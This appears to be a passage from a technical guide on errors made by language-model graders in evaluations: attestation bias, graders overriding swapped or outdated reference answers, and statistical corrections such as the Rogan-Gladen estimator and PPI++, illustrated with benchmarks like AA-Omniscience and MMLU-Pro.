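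A language-model grader can also be too lenient. In *The RAT* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged a system that answers HotpotQA questions from retrieved passages. The grader accepted most of the system's successes but also many of its failures, so it overestimated the success rate. It followed a framework designed to judge the relevance of passages and answers, and relevance may be an easier standard to meet than agreement with a reference.

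A check can also miss errors because of how developers use its output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic pass-or-fail test flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language-model judge behind the test had often noted such problems, and wrote a possible bug report for 125 conversations in a set of 220, but the test did not use these notes. Because this was a fault in the system's design, the figures are weak evidence of how often a grader accepts wrong answers when it has a reference.

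High agreement between a grader and people does not show whether the remaining errors are mostly false accepts or false rejects. In *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination across languages, people who could not see GPT-4o's labels agreed with them on 91.1% of answers (kappa 0.82). If the remaining disagreements all went in the same direction, they could shift the measured hallucination rate by about nine points.

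An evaluator should reread some disagreements before treating them as the grader's mistakes. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), graders looked for any factual error in answers based on supplied passages, while the labels recorded only whether an answer had repeated one planted error. People reviewed 25 answers that were labelled as avoiding the planted error but flagged by a grader. The grader had found a different, genuine error in 22 of them. Two others had the wrong label, one was unclear, and none was a definite false alarm.

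## Graders that trust their own knowledge over the reference

An entailment verdict should depend only on the two texts and on general background knowledge, so a judge must not use the fact that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics. A language model usually knows that fact already, and the knowledge can distort its verdict in two ways:

- Attestation bias: the model affirms a hypothesis it already believes, whatever the premise.
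- Reference override: the model grades by its own knowledge when the reference answer conflicts with it.

A model's "belief" here means only what it answers when nobody supplies a premise or a reference.

### Attestation bias

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the first fault in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They started with pairs in which a premise, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", entails a hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas." They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, which turned this example into "George Bush resided in Texas." Only 9.6% of the new premises happened to entail their hypothesis, so almost every "entailment" verdict is a mistake.

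They also asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. GPT-3.5 found entailment in 41.3% of the random pairs when it had called the hypothesis true, and in 18.8% of the others. The ratio between these rates was 2.2, compared with 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

In the forward test the hypothesis is the reference answer, which is usually true and often well known. The bias could therefore cause false accepts. For example, "Madrid hosted the Games" might pass because the reference, "Barcelona hosted the Games", is true regardless of the answer being graded. This is an inference from the test's design, since McKenna and colleagues did not study answer grading. Most of their random premises were neutral, while a wrong answer usually contradicts the reference and should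 be easier to reject. Vague replies such as "A Spanish city hosted the Games" are closer to the random premises, so they are probably more likely to be wrongly accepted.

In the reverse test, the hypothesis is the generated answer. A grader that trusts its own knowledge over the reference would be more likely to accept true details that the reference omits, but also any mistake that it shares with the model under test.

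Researchers still considered the bias an unsolved problem after 2023. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to exploit it by rewriting a premise into several well-attested variants and combining the verdicts on them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, reduced it by training models on counterfactual examples.

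The closest test on newer models uses syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 arguments followed from their premises. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a plausible conclusion followed or an implausible one did not than when plausibility and validity conflicted. The gap was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

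The larger gaps are inflated because, by the published counts, 64 of the 82 matching arguments were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones were. A model that rejected every argument would therefore show a gap of 52 points, even if plausibility had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.3 70B accepted fewer than half of the valid arguments, and that alone would produce about 23 points of its 31.6-point gap. The small gaps of the best models are more reliable because they were almost always right.

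### The swapped-reference experiment

*Judging Against the Reference* (Dongryeol Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether graders override the reference. It takes questions from Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (questions sorted by how quickly their answers change), and replaces each reference answer with a wrong one in two ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, it replaces Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, which for the same question is the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

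For each question, they also had GPT-4o write two full answers, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the swapped reference. Pairing each answer with each reference gives four pairings. A grader that follows the reference should accept an answer that matches it and reject one that doesn't, even if the reference is absurd. Thirteen models graded the pairings with the prompt from SimpleQA, and people checked that every pairing had the right label.

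The table gives results for some of the graders on SciQ with random swaps. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are error rates.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejects an answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the true answer against the swapped reference | Accepts the swapped answer against the true reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
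| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 52.9 | 76.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 | 3.3 |

GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejects, and it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. Half of the pairings should be rejected, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%, and GPT-4o did no better. Its Youden's *J* against swapped references was about zero. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse, because they accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the swapped reference.

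The two versions of Qwen-3-4B had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. The ordinary version rejected answers that matched the reference, while the version trained to reason before replying accepted true answers that contradicted it. GPT-5 made few errors, mostly of the second kind. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which determines whether overriding the reference raises or lowers a measured error rate.

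The last two columns are also relevant to attestation bias. In both, the answer disagrees with the reference, so the grader should reject it. With random swaps on SciQ and Natural Questions, all thirteen graders made more false accepts when the reference was false and the answer true than when the reference was true. Belief in the generated answer evidently mattered more than belief in the reference, which would have had the opposite effect. The experiment does not rule out attestation bias in an explicit entailment test, because the SimpleQA prompt has graders compare the answer with the reference and never mentions entailment.

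### When graders override the reference

Plausible swaps lowered grading accuracy less than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. Swaps also affected graders less on PopQA than on SciQ, which asks about settled facts. On FreshQA, the accuracy gap between original and swapped references was smallest for fast-changing facts. Larger models were not consistently better.

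Dongryeol Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict with the grader's beliefs. To test this, they took questions from Natural Questions that a grader had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap between the original and swapped references almost vanished. This shows that graders can follow an incorrect reference, but it is weaker evidence that conflict causes the failures, because the original reference conflicted with the grader's belief on these questions and the grader still handled it about as well as the swapped one. A likely explanation is that models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the conflict was too mild to affect the grading.

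Changing the prompt did not stop GPT-4o from relying on its own knowledge over the reference. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the reference was swapped.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
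| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |

The explicit instruction was the only change that helped in all eight combinations of dataset and swap. It tells the grader that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and that it must not override the reference. Evaluators who use this instruction should avoid forbidding true details that the reference omits, since Valjakka and colleagues found that such a rule causes many false rejects.

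Reasoning before the verdict made grading much worse on SciQ's random swaps. In one case the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that the enemy was Shere Khan, and it rejected the answer. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the grader had relied on outside knowledge in all of them. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with syllogisms, where step-by-step reasoning often justified a plausible conclusion that did not follow from the premises.

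In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found signs of override without swapping references. GPT-4o graded 50 answers based on supplied passages, some of which were false. Its average kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In their example, the question is whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference is "Yes". The answer agrees but repeats the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. The forward test would accept this answer, but a standard of factual correctness would not, so the example partly reflects a disagreement about which rule to apply.

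Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, though not as a grader. When they told it to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. They suspect that stronger models may make worse graders for this reason. GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference experiment suggest the opposite, so each newer grader needs to be tested separately.

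With the original references, GPT-4o graded about 98% of answers correctly. Override matters only where the grader and the reference disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 1,000 questions, and the model under test gives the reference answer to 20 of those. At GPT-4o's override rate on SciQ, the grader would reject about 17 of the 20, adding 1.7 percentage points to the measured error rate. The effect could be far larger on company documents, fictional settings or datasets that deliberately contain false facts.

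### Wrong and outdated references

Sometimes the grader is right and the reference is wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for questions whose answers change over time in five datasets and compared the references with current answers retrieved from the web. As of July 2025, the share of these time-sensitive questions with outdated references was 24% in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These figures are approximate, because a manual review found that about one in ten of the retrieved answers was wrong.

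A grader that faithfully follows outdated references would take more points from a model with more current knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the reference contradicted on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 9% to 11% for Llama-3.2-3B.

One of the outdated questions asks for the most populous country. The reference is "China", but India has since overtaken it. A grader that follows the protocol accepts "China" and rejects "India". A grader that overrides the reference does the opposite. Its verdicts are factually right, but they are errors if "correct" means agreement with the reference.

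Even when the goal is to measure factual correctness, letting the grader override the reference is unreliable, because the grader may be the one that is out of date. If someone corrects the reference to "India", a grader whose training data predate the change could reject the right answer. In the FreshQA results, graders also overrode references least on fast-changing facts, where outdated references are most common. And because each grader overrides in different cases, the measured accuracy depends on what the grader knows. A model with the same misconceptions as the grader would gain an unfair advantage.

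Repairing the references first is better. In the checks by Jiang and colleagues, a language model found all the time-sensitive questions and was 90% accurate overall, so it could produce a shortlist of questions for people to update, date or remove. The evaluator can also ask the grader to report separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. A person then reviews the suspect references, and the judgment of whether the answer matches still follows the protocol.

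### A test with forty questions

An evaluator can check a grader for both faults with about 40 questions from the dataset:

1. Ask the grader each question without a reference, and keep only questions that it answers correctly. Otherwise there may be no belief for the false reference to contradict.
2. Write a false reference of the same type for each question, such as "Seville" for "Barcelona". Make half of them plausible and half unrelated to the topic.
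3. Write a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and grade all four pairings with the prompt intended for the real evaluation.
4. Write a vague answer that fits both references, such as "A Spanish city hosted the Games", and grade it against each.

The pairings with a false reference test for override. The evaluator should count rejected matches and accepted mismatches separately.

The vague answers test for attestation bias. They entail neither reference, so a strict forward test rejects them against both. A grader that accepts them more often against the true reference probably does so because it has learned that the reference is true. The premise stays the same and only the hypothesis changes, so general leniency would raise acceptances against both references and wouldn't be mistaken for this bias.

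Forty questions can expose a serious fault but are too few to measure a small one. A grader like GPT-4o on SciQ would reject about 25 of the 40 answers that match a false reference, 17 in the unrelated half and 8 in the plausible half. A grader that made no such mistakes on the 40 questions could still have a true error rate of about 7%. An attestation bias as large as GPT-3.5's would produce about 17 false accepts with true references and 8 with false ones, and that difference would justify a larger test. The evaluator should keep all these items out of the audit sample, because the artificial conflicts would make the grader look much worse than it is on ordinary answers.

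If a grader fails the test, the simplest remedy is to try another one and test that too. For explicit entailment tests, another option is to replace names with labels such as "city X". When McKenna and colleagues did this, belief affected the verdicts less, but GPT-3.5 recognised only 76% of the true entailments, down from 92%. Masking names would also remove clues that a grader needs, for example to recognise that Tom Felton and Thomas Andrew Felton are the same person.

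## Correcting a measured accuracy and comparing models

An evaluator who knows a check's sensitivity and specificity can calculate what accuracy it should measure for a given true accuracy, then reverse the calculation to estimate the true accuracy from a measured one. The error rates must fit the model under test, because the wrong rates can make the corrected accuracy less accurate than the uncorrected one.

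### How the bias depends on the model

Let *θ* be the model's true accuracy, *Se* the check's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The accepted answers come from two groups. Correct answers make up a share *θ* of the total, and the check accepts a share *Se* of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − *θ*, and the check accepts a share 1 − *Sp* of those. The expected measured accuracy *p* is therefore

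*p* = *θ* × *Se* + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives

*p* = *J* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*),

where *J* is Youden's *J*, or *Se* + *Sp* − 1. For a check with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, this is *p* = 0.75*θ* + 0.15.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | +15 |
| 30% | 37.5% | +7.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 75% | −5 |
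| 98% | 88.5% | −9.5 |

The bias changes sign where *p* equals *θ*, which happens at

*θ* = (1 − *Sp*) / ((1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)).

This check's false accepts and false rejects cancel when a model's true accuracy is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. Chungpa Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient check, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

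The check in the table cannot give any model an average score above 90% or below 15%. If the best models on a leaderboard all score just below 90%, the cause may be the check rather than the questions. The check also shrinks the differences between models. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 98% would score 82.5% and 88.5%, which reduces an eight-point gap to six. The check distorts error rates more in relative terms, since the better model is wrong 2% of the time but would have a measured error rate of 11.5%.

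### Reversing the formula

Solving the equation for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Chungpa Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. In the running example of 1,000 answers, the measured accuracy was 75%. The corrected figure is (0.75 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.60/0.75 = 80%, which matches the true accuracy.

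In practice, the evaluator has to estimate all three inputs. Suppose the check grades *n* answers, and people label a separate audit sample with *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited numbers of test questions, wrong answers in the audit and correct answers in the audit. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. To adjust this interval for small samples, Chungpa Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind *Se* and *Sp*, and about two of each to the count behind *p*. They also shift its centre slightly and cut off any part below 0% or above 100%.

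Suppose people label another 200 answers from the model in the running example. The check accepts 144 of the 160 answers they label correct and rejects 34 of the 40 they label wrong. The adjusted interval runs from 72.7% to 86.9%. An interval that ignores the check's errors is much narrower, from 72.3% to 77.7%, but it excludes the true accuracy of 80%.

In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 test answers, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, for true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The unadjusted interval, which doesn't account for the check's errors, almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the accuracy where the bias changes sign.

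Chungpa Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won, using a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. The intervals contained the win rate in the remaining votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but they averaged 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

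### How many answers to label

Chungpa Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers, to get a rough idea of the check's error rates. The evaluator then divides the remaining labels so that

*m*₀ = (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)) × *m*₁.

For 200 labels in the running example, the rule assigns 142 to correct answers and 58 to wrong ones. This makes the interval about 8% shorter than an equal split would. But a plain random sample, with about 160 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, gives just as short an interval in this example. It is also easier to collect, because nobody knows which answers are correct before labelling them.

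As a guide to how many labels are needed in total, they give a case in which about 200, split equally, bring the width of the interval below ten points. This case is too favourable for planning because about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. The measured accuracy is 30% and the specificity is 70%, so false accepts alone would account for the whole score and the corrected accuracy is zero. Even with the cut, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 200 labels.

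A more basic problem is that the human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the labels combined with the check. In the running example, people found 160 of the 200 audited answers correct. This gives an estimate of 80%, with an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%, which is narrower than the interval from the Rogan-Gladen estimator. That estimator uses the audit only to estimate the check's error rates and leaves out how many of the audited answers were correct.

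Chungpa Lee and colleagues worked out when the check adds enough information to make up for this, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the model's accuracy must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With both at 90%, the correction beats the labels alone for accuracies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

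### Using the labels twice: PPI++

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan-Gladen estimator with methods that also use the accuracy in the audit sample. The simplest is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It takes the measured accuracy, subtracts the share of audited answers that were false accepts and adds the share that were false rejects. PPI++ is a refinement that starts from the human labels instead:

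*θ* = *a* + *λ* × (*p* − *p*ₐ).

Here *a* is the share of audited answers that people labelled correct, *p*ₐ is the share of the same answers that the check accepted, *p* is the share it accepted in the main evaluation, and *λ* is the weight given to the check. Suppose people label 84% of the audited answers correct, and the check accepts 78% of the audited answers but only 75% of those in the main evaluation. The audit sample was then probably a little too easy. With *λ* = 0.53, PPI++ lowers the estimate to 84 − 0.53 × 3 = 82.4%.

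The value of *λ* that gives the smallest variance is

*λ* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *J* × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *m* is the number of audited answers. For the running example it is 0.53. A worse check has a lower *J* and so gets less weight. If *J* is zero, the estimate is simply the accuracy in the audit sample, so a useless check does no harm.

The next table applies the standard formulas, without small-sample adjustments, to the running example, whose main evaluation has 1,000 answers. The last column gives the number of labels needed for a margin of five points either way.

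| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.8 points | 545 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | 245 |
| PPI | ±5.3 points | 230 |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points | 145 |

Yiqun Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any standard estimator can be with the same data. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a single model with its own audit sample.

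PPI and PPI++ require the audited answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. An evaluator who deliberately labelled more of the rejected answers must weight the labels first. Using labels of a different model's answers is worse. If the audit from the running example is applied to a model whose true accuracy is 40% and whose measured accuracy is 45%, PPI++ gives 80 + 0.53 × (45 − 75) = 64%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct value, (0.45 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 40%, because it uses only the check's sensitivity and specificity from the audit.

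James Fiedler shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that PPI++ can correct for the difference between models only if *λ* is 1/*J*. In the example, that gives 80 + (45 − 75)/0.75 = 40%. But with this *λ*, PPI++ is the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and loses its extra precision. Evaluators who want to reuse labels across models have to divide by *J* with either method.

### When the correction breaks down

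Dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the measured accuracy. An error of one point becomes 1.3 points if *J* is 0.75, 3.3 points if it is 0.3, and ten points if it is 0.1. When *J* is zero, the formula is undefined. The check then accepts the same share of wrong answers as of correct ones, so accuracy can't be estimated from the number of answers it accepts.

The formula can also give a corrected accuracy above 100%, if the measured accuracy is higher than the sensitivity, or below zero, if the measured accuracy is lower than 1 − *Sp*. With the check from the running example, a model that scored 95% would have a corrected accuracy of 107%, and one that scored 12% would have −4%. A result slightly above 100% or below zero can be due to chance. A result far outside that range suggests that the error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones under test, and rounding it to 100% or zero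 would hide the problem.

Ravikumar blames the negative hallucination rates in his film results on the labels, since only three of the 43 labelled titles were missing from the catalogue. With three titles, the estimated share of missing titles that the judge detects can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. But his published figures imply that a single false reject was enough to make the rates negative. The judge rejected one of the 40 titles in the catalogue, or 2.5%. Three of the models had measured hallucination rates of 2.0% or less, so subtracting 2.5 points for false rejects takes them below zero.

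On Amazon toys, where he had 37 labels in one class and 41 in the other, all four corrected rates were usable. They ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%, compared with 49.3% to 61.0% before the correction. Dividing by *J* widens the measured differences between models, even when those differences are partly noise.

Correction cannot help if the check never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues studied an automatic test that missed every defect in one batch of conversations, and for that test the formula gives a corrected defect rate of zero or less.

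When a test flags some cases but misses most defects, the corrected defect rate depends heavily on how often the test raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test that flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the defective ones. If it never raises a false alarm, the corrected defect rate is 50%. If it flags 5% of sound conversations, the corrected rate is 33%. They had not measured the false alarm rate, so they present these figures only as an illustration. An evaluator who has measured only one of the two error rates should likewise publish a range of results.

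### Hallucination rates that exclude correct answers

To measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, some benchmarks define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and abstentions. Because this total excludes correct answers, a few false rejects can change the rate a great deal.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 4 wrongly and declines to answer 36. Its hallucination rate is 4/(4 + 36), or 10%. If the check rejects 3 of the correct answers, the measured hallucination rate rises to 7/(7 + 36), or 16%, while measured accuracy falls only from 60% to 57%.

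The effect is much larger for more accurate models because the check has more correct answers to wrongly reject, and there are fewer other answers to dilute the mistakes. The three models below all have a true hallucination rate of 10%, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of each model's correct answers.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstained | False rejects | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
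| 200 | 80 | 720 | 10 | 11% |
| 600 | 40 | 360 | 30 | 16% |
| 900 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 38% |

AA-Omniscience, a well-known benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a rate of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* as a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones.

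Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's net score, its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of incorrect ones, is 54. Carbon's two figures together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and that the other 37% were partially answered or not attempted, which is very close to the example with 100 questions.

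Carbon therefore had about 137 incorrect answers. If 60 of these were false rejects, Carbon's true hallucination rate would be about 6.5% instead of 11%. A grader with 97% sensitivity would make about that many false rejects. Neither the original paper nor the current method page gives the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so a reader cannot tell how much of the rate comes from grading errors. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their original grader because it agreed with manual grading more than three other models did.

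The benchmark's design should keep false rejects low. Models are instructed to reply with only the answer, and the questions specify the format, for instance "to one decimal place", so replies should contain few of the extra details that caused many false rejects in the audits of longer answers.

Whether an answer is graded incorrect or partial also affects the rate, because a partial answer counts only in the denominator. If the check in the 100-question example graded the 3 correct answers as partial instead of incorrect, the rate would be 4/43, or 9%. The grading prompt in the original paper could lead to inconsistent grades. It defines a partial answer as accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Yet when the reference is version "1.5.0" of a program, it tells the grader to mark "1.5" as incorrect, even though it describes that answer as "correct but incomplete".

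If the grader recognises abstentions reliably, an evaluator can correct the rate by applying the Rogan-Gladen estimator only to the attempted answers. In the example, the check accepted 57 of 64 attempts, or 89.1%. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 1, the corrected share is 93.75%, or 60 of the 64. This recovers the 4 wrong answers and the 10% rate.

If the grader confuses several grades, the evaluator needs a full table of how often the grader gives each grade to answers that deserve another. Chungpa Lee and colleagues extend the correction to this case and simulate it with six grades, like the scores that reviewers give to conference papers. For 250 items that deserved the grade "weak accept", the simulated judge's raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265. The corrected counts varied more between runs because the 200 labels were spread across six grades.

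### Comparing models with different error rates

A check's error rates can depend on how a model writes, so the check can favour one model over another. For example, it might have a sensitivity of 0.95 on one model's short answers and 0.85 on another model's long answers, with a specificity of 0.85 for both.

| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Measured accuracy | 79.0% | 73.8% |
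| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 80% | 84% |
| Corrected with the terse model's error rates | 80% | 73.5% |

The wordy model is four points more accurate than the terse model but scores 5.2 points lower. Correcting both scores with the terse model's error rates widens that gap to 6.5 points. Using the same error rates for both models can never repair a reversed ranking, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both by the same *J*. Since *J* is less than 1, the division also widens the gap.

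Differences of this size also occur in real evaluations. In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged answers from three models, using a prompt that asked for factual correctness. Their counts imply that its sensitivity was 73% on Mistral-7B's answers and 90% on the other two models' answers, while its specificity was almost the same for both groups. Mistral-7B's true accuracy was 49.0%, but its measured accuracy was 41.3%, and a correction using the error rates from the other two models would lower it further, to 37.6%. Regex scoring is another example, since it moved models many places in a ranking according to how well they followed the requested format.

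Fiedler derives the error that borrowed rates cause. If an evaluator corrects model A with the error rates for model B, the bias in A's accuracy is

[*θ* × (*Se*ᴬ − *Se*ᴮ) − (1 − *θ*) × (*Sp*ᴬ − *Sp*ᴮ)] / *J*ᴮ,

where *θ* is A's true accuracy. For the wordy model, this is 0.84 × (−0.10)/0.80, or −10.5 points. For models that are usually right, a difference in sensitivity matters far more than an equal difference in specificity.

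He recommends comparing *J* between the models before using one model's error rates to correct the other's accuracy, but models with equal *J* can still have different error rates. Suppose the check has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 for the first model, and 0.85 and 0.95 for the second, so that *J* is 0.80 for both. By his formula, correcting the second model with the first model's error rates makes its accuracy 12.5 points too low. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

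### A test on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler first tested shared error rates in simulations. One model was always five points more accurate than the other, and sensitivity equaled specificity. In one series, he kept the difference in *J* between the models at 0.05 and lowered the judge's overall quality. The Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of *J*. In the other series, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest difference in *J*, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. The PPI++ intervals, which used separate labels for each model, stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

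He then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The questions have an answer key, so he could compare every estimate with the model's true accuracy.

The judges saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the final answer letter or the answer key, and had to say whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. This is much harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so the values of *J* are not typical of entailment checks or of graders that see a reference answer. Fiedler also measured the judges' errors by whether the model had chosen the right letter, so a judge that correctly rejected faulty reasoning would be counted as making a false reject if that reasoning happened to lead to the right letter.

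Differences in the table are in percentage points, and a positive one means that Gemma 3 was more accurate. The shared correction uses Qwen's error rates for both models. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels, but from both models.

| Subject | Judge | *J*, Gemma 3 | *J*, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
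| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
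| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Mistral Large ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen answered 71.8%, but Mistral Large accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. As a result, Gemma 3 scored 69.9% and Qwen scored 82.6%. The shared correction widened Qwen's lead to 33 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favor, which excludes Gemma 3's actual lead of 4.8 points.

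The 95% intervals contained the true difference in two of the eight comparisons without a correction and in two with the shared correction. Rogan-Gladen intervals based on each model's own error rates contained it in all eight, but were 16 to 116 points wide. The interval for biology with Mistral Large, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be informative.

PPI++ did best overall, with seven of its eight intervals containing the true difference, all except the one for biology with Mistral Large. With both judges, PPI++ overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology by nine or ten points. *J* was so low for Gemma 3 that PPI++ relied almost entirely on the human labels, and Gemma 3 had probably done better on the labelled questions than on the rest. These overestimates are not independent, because the two judges used the same split of the questions.

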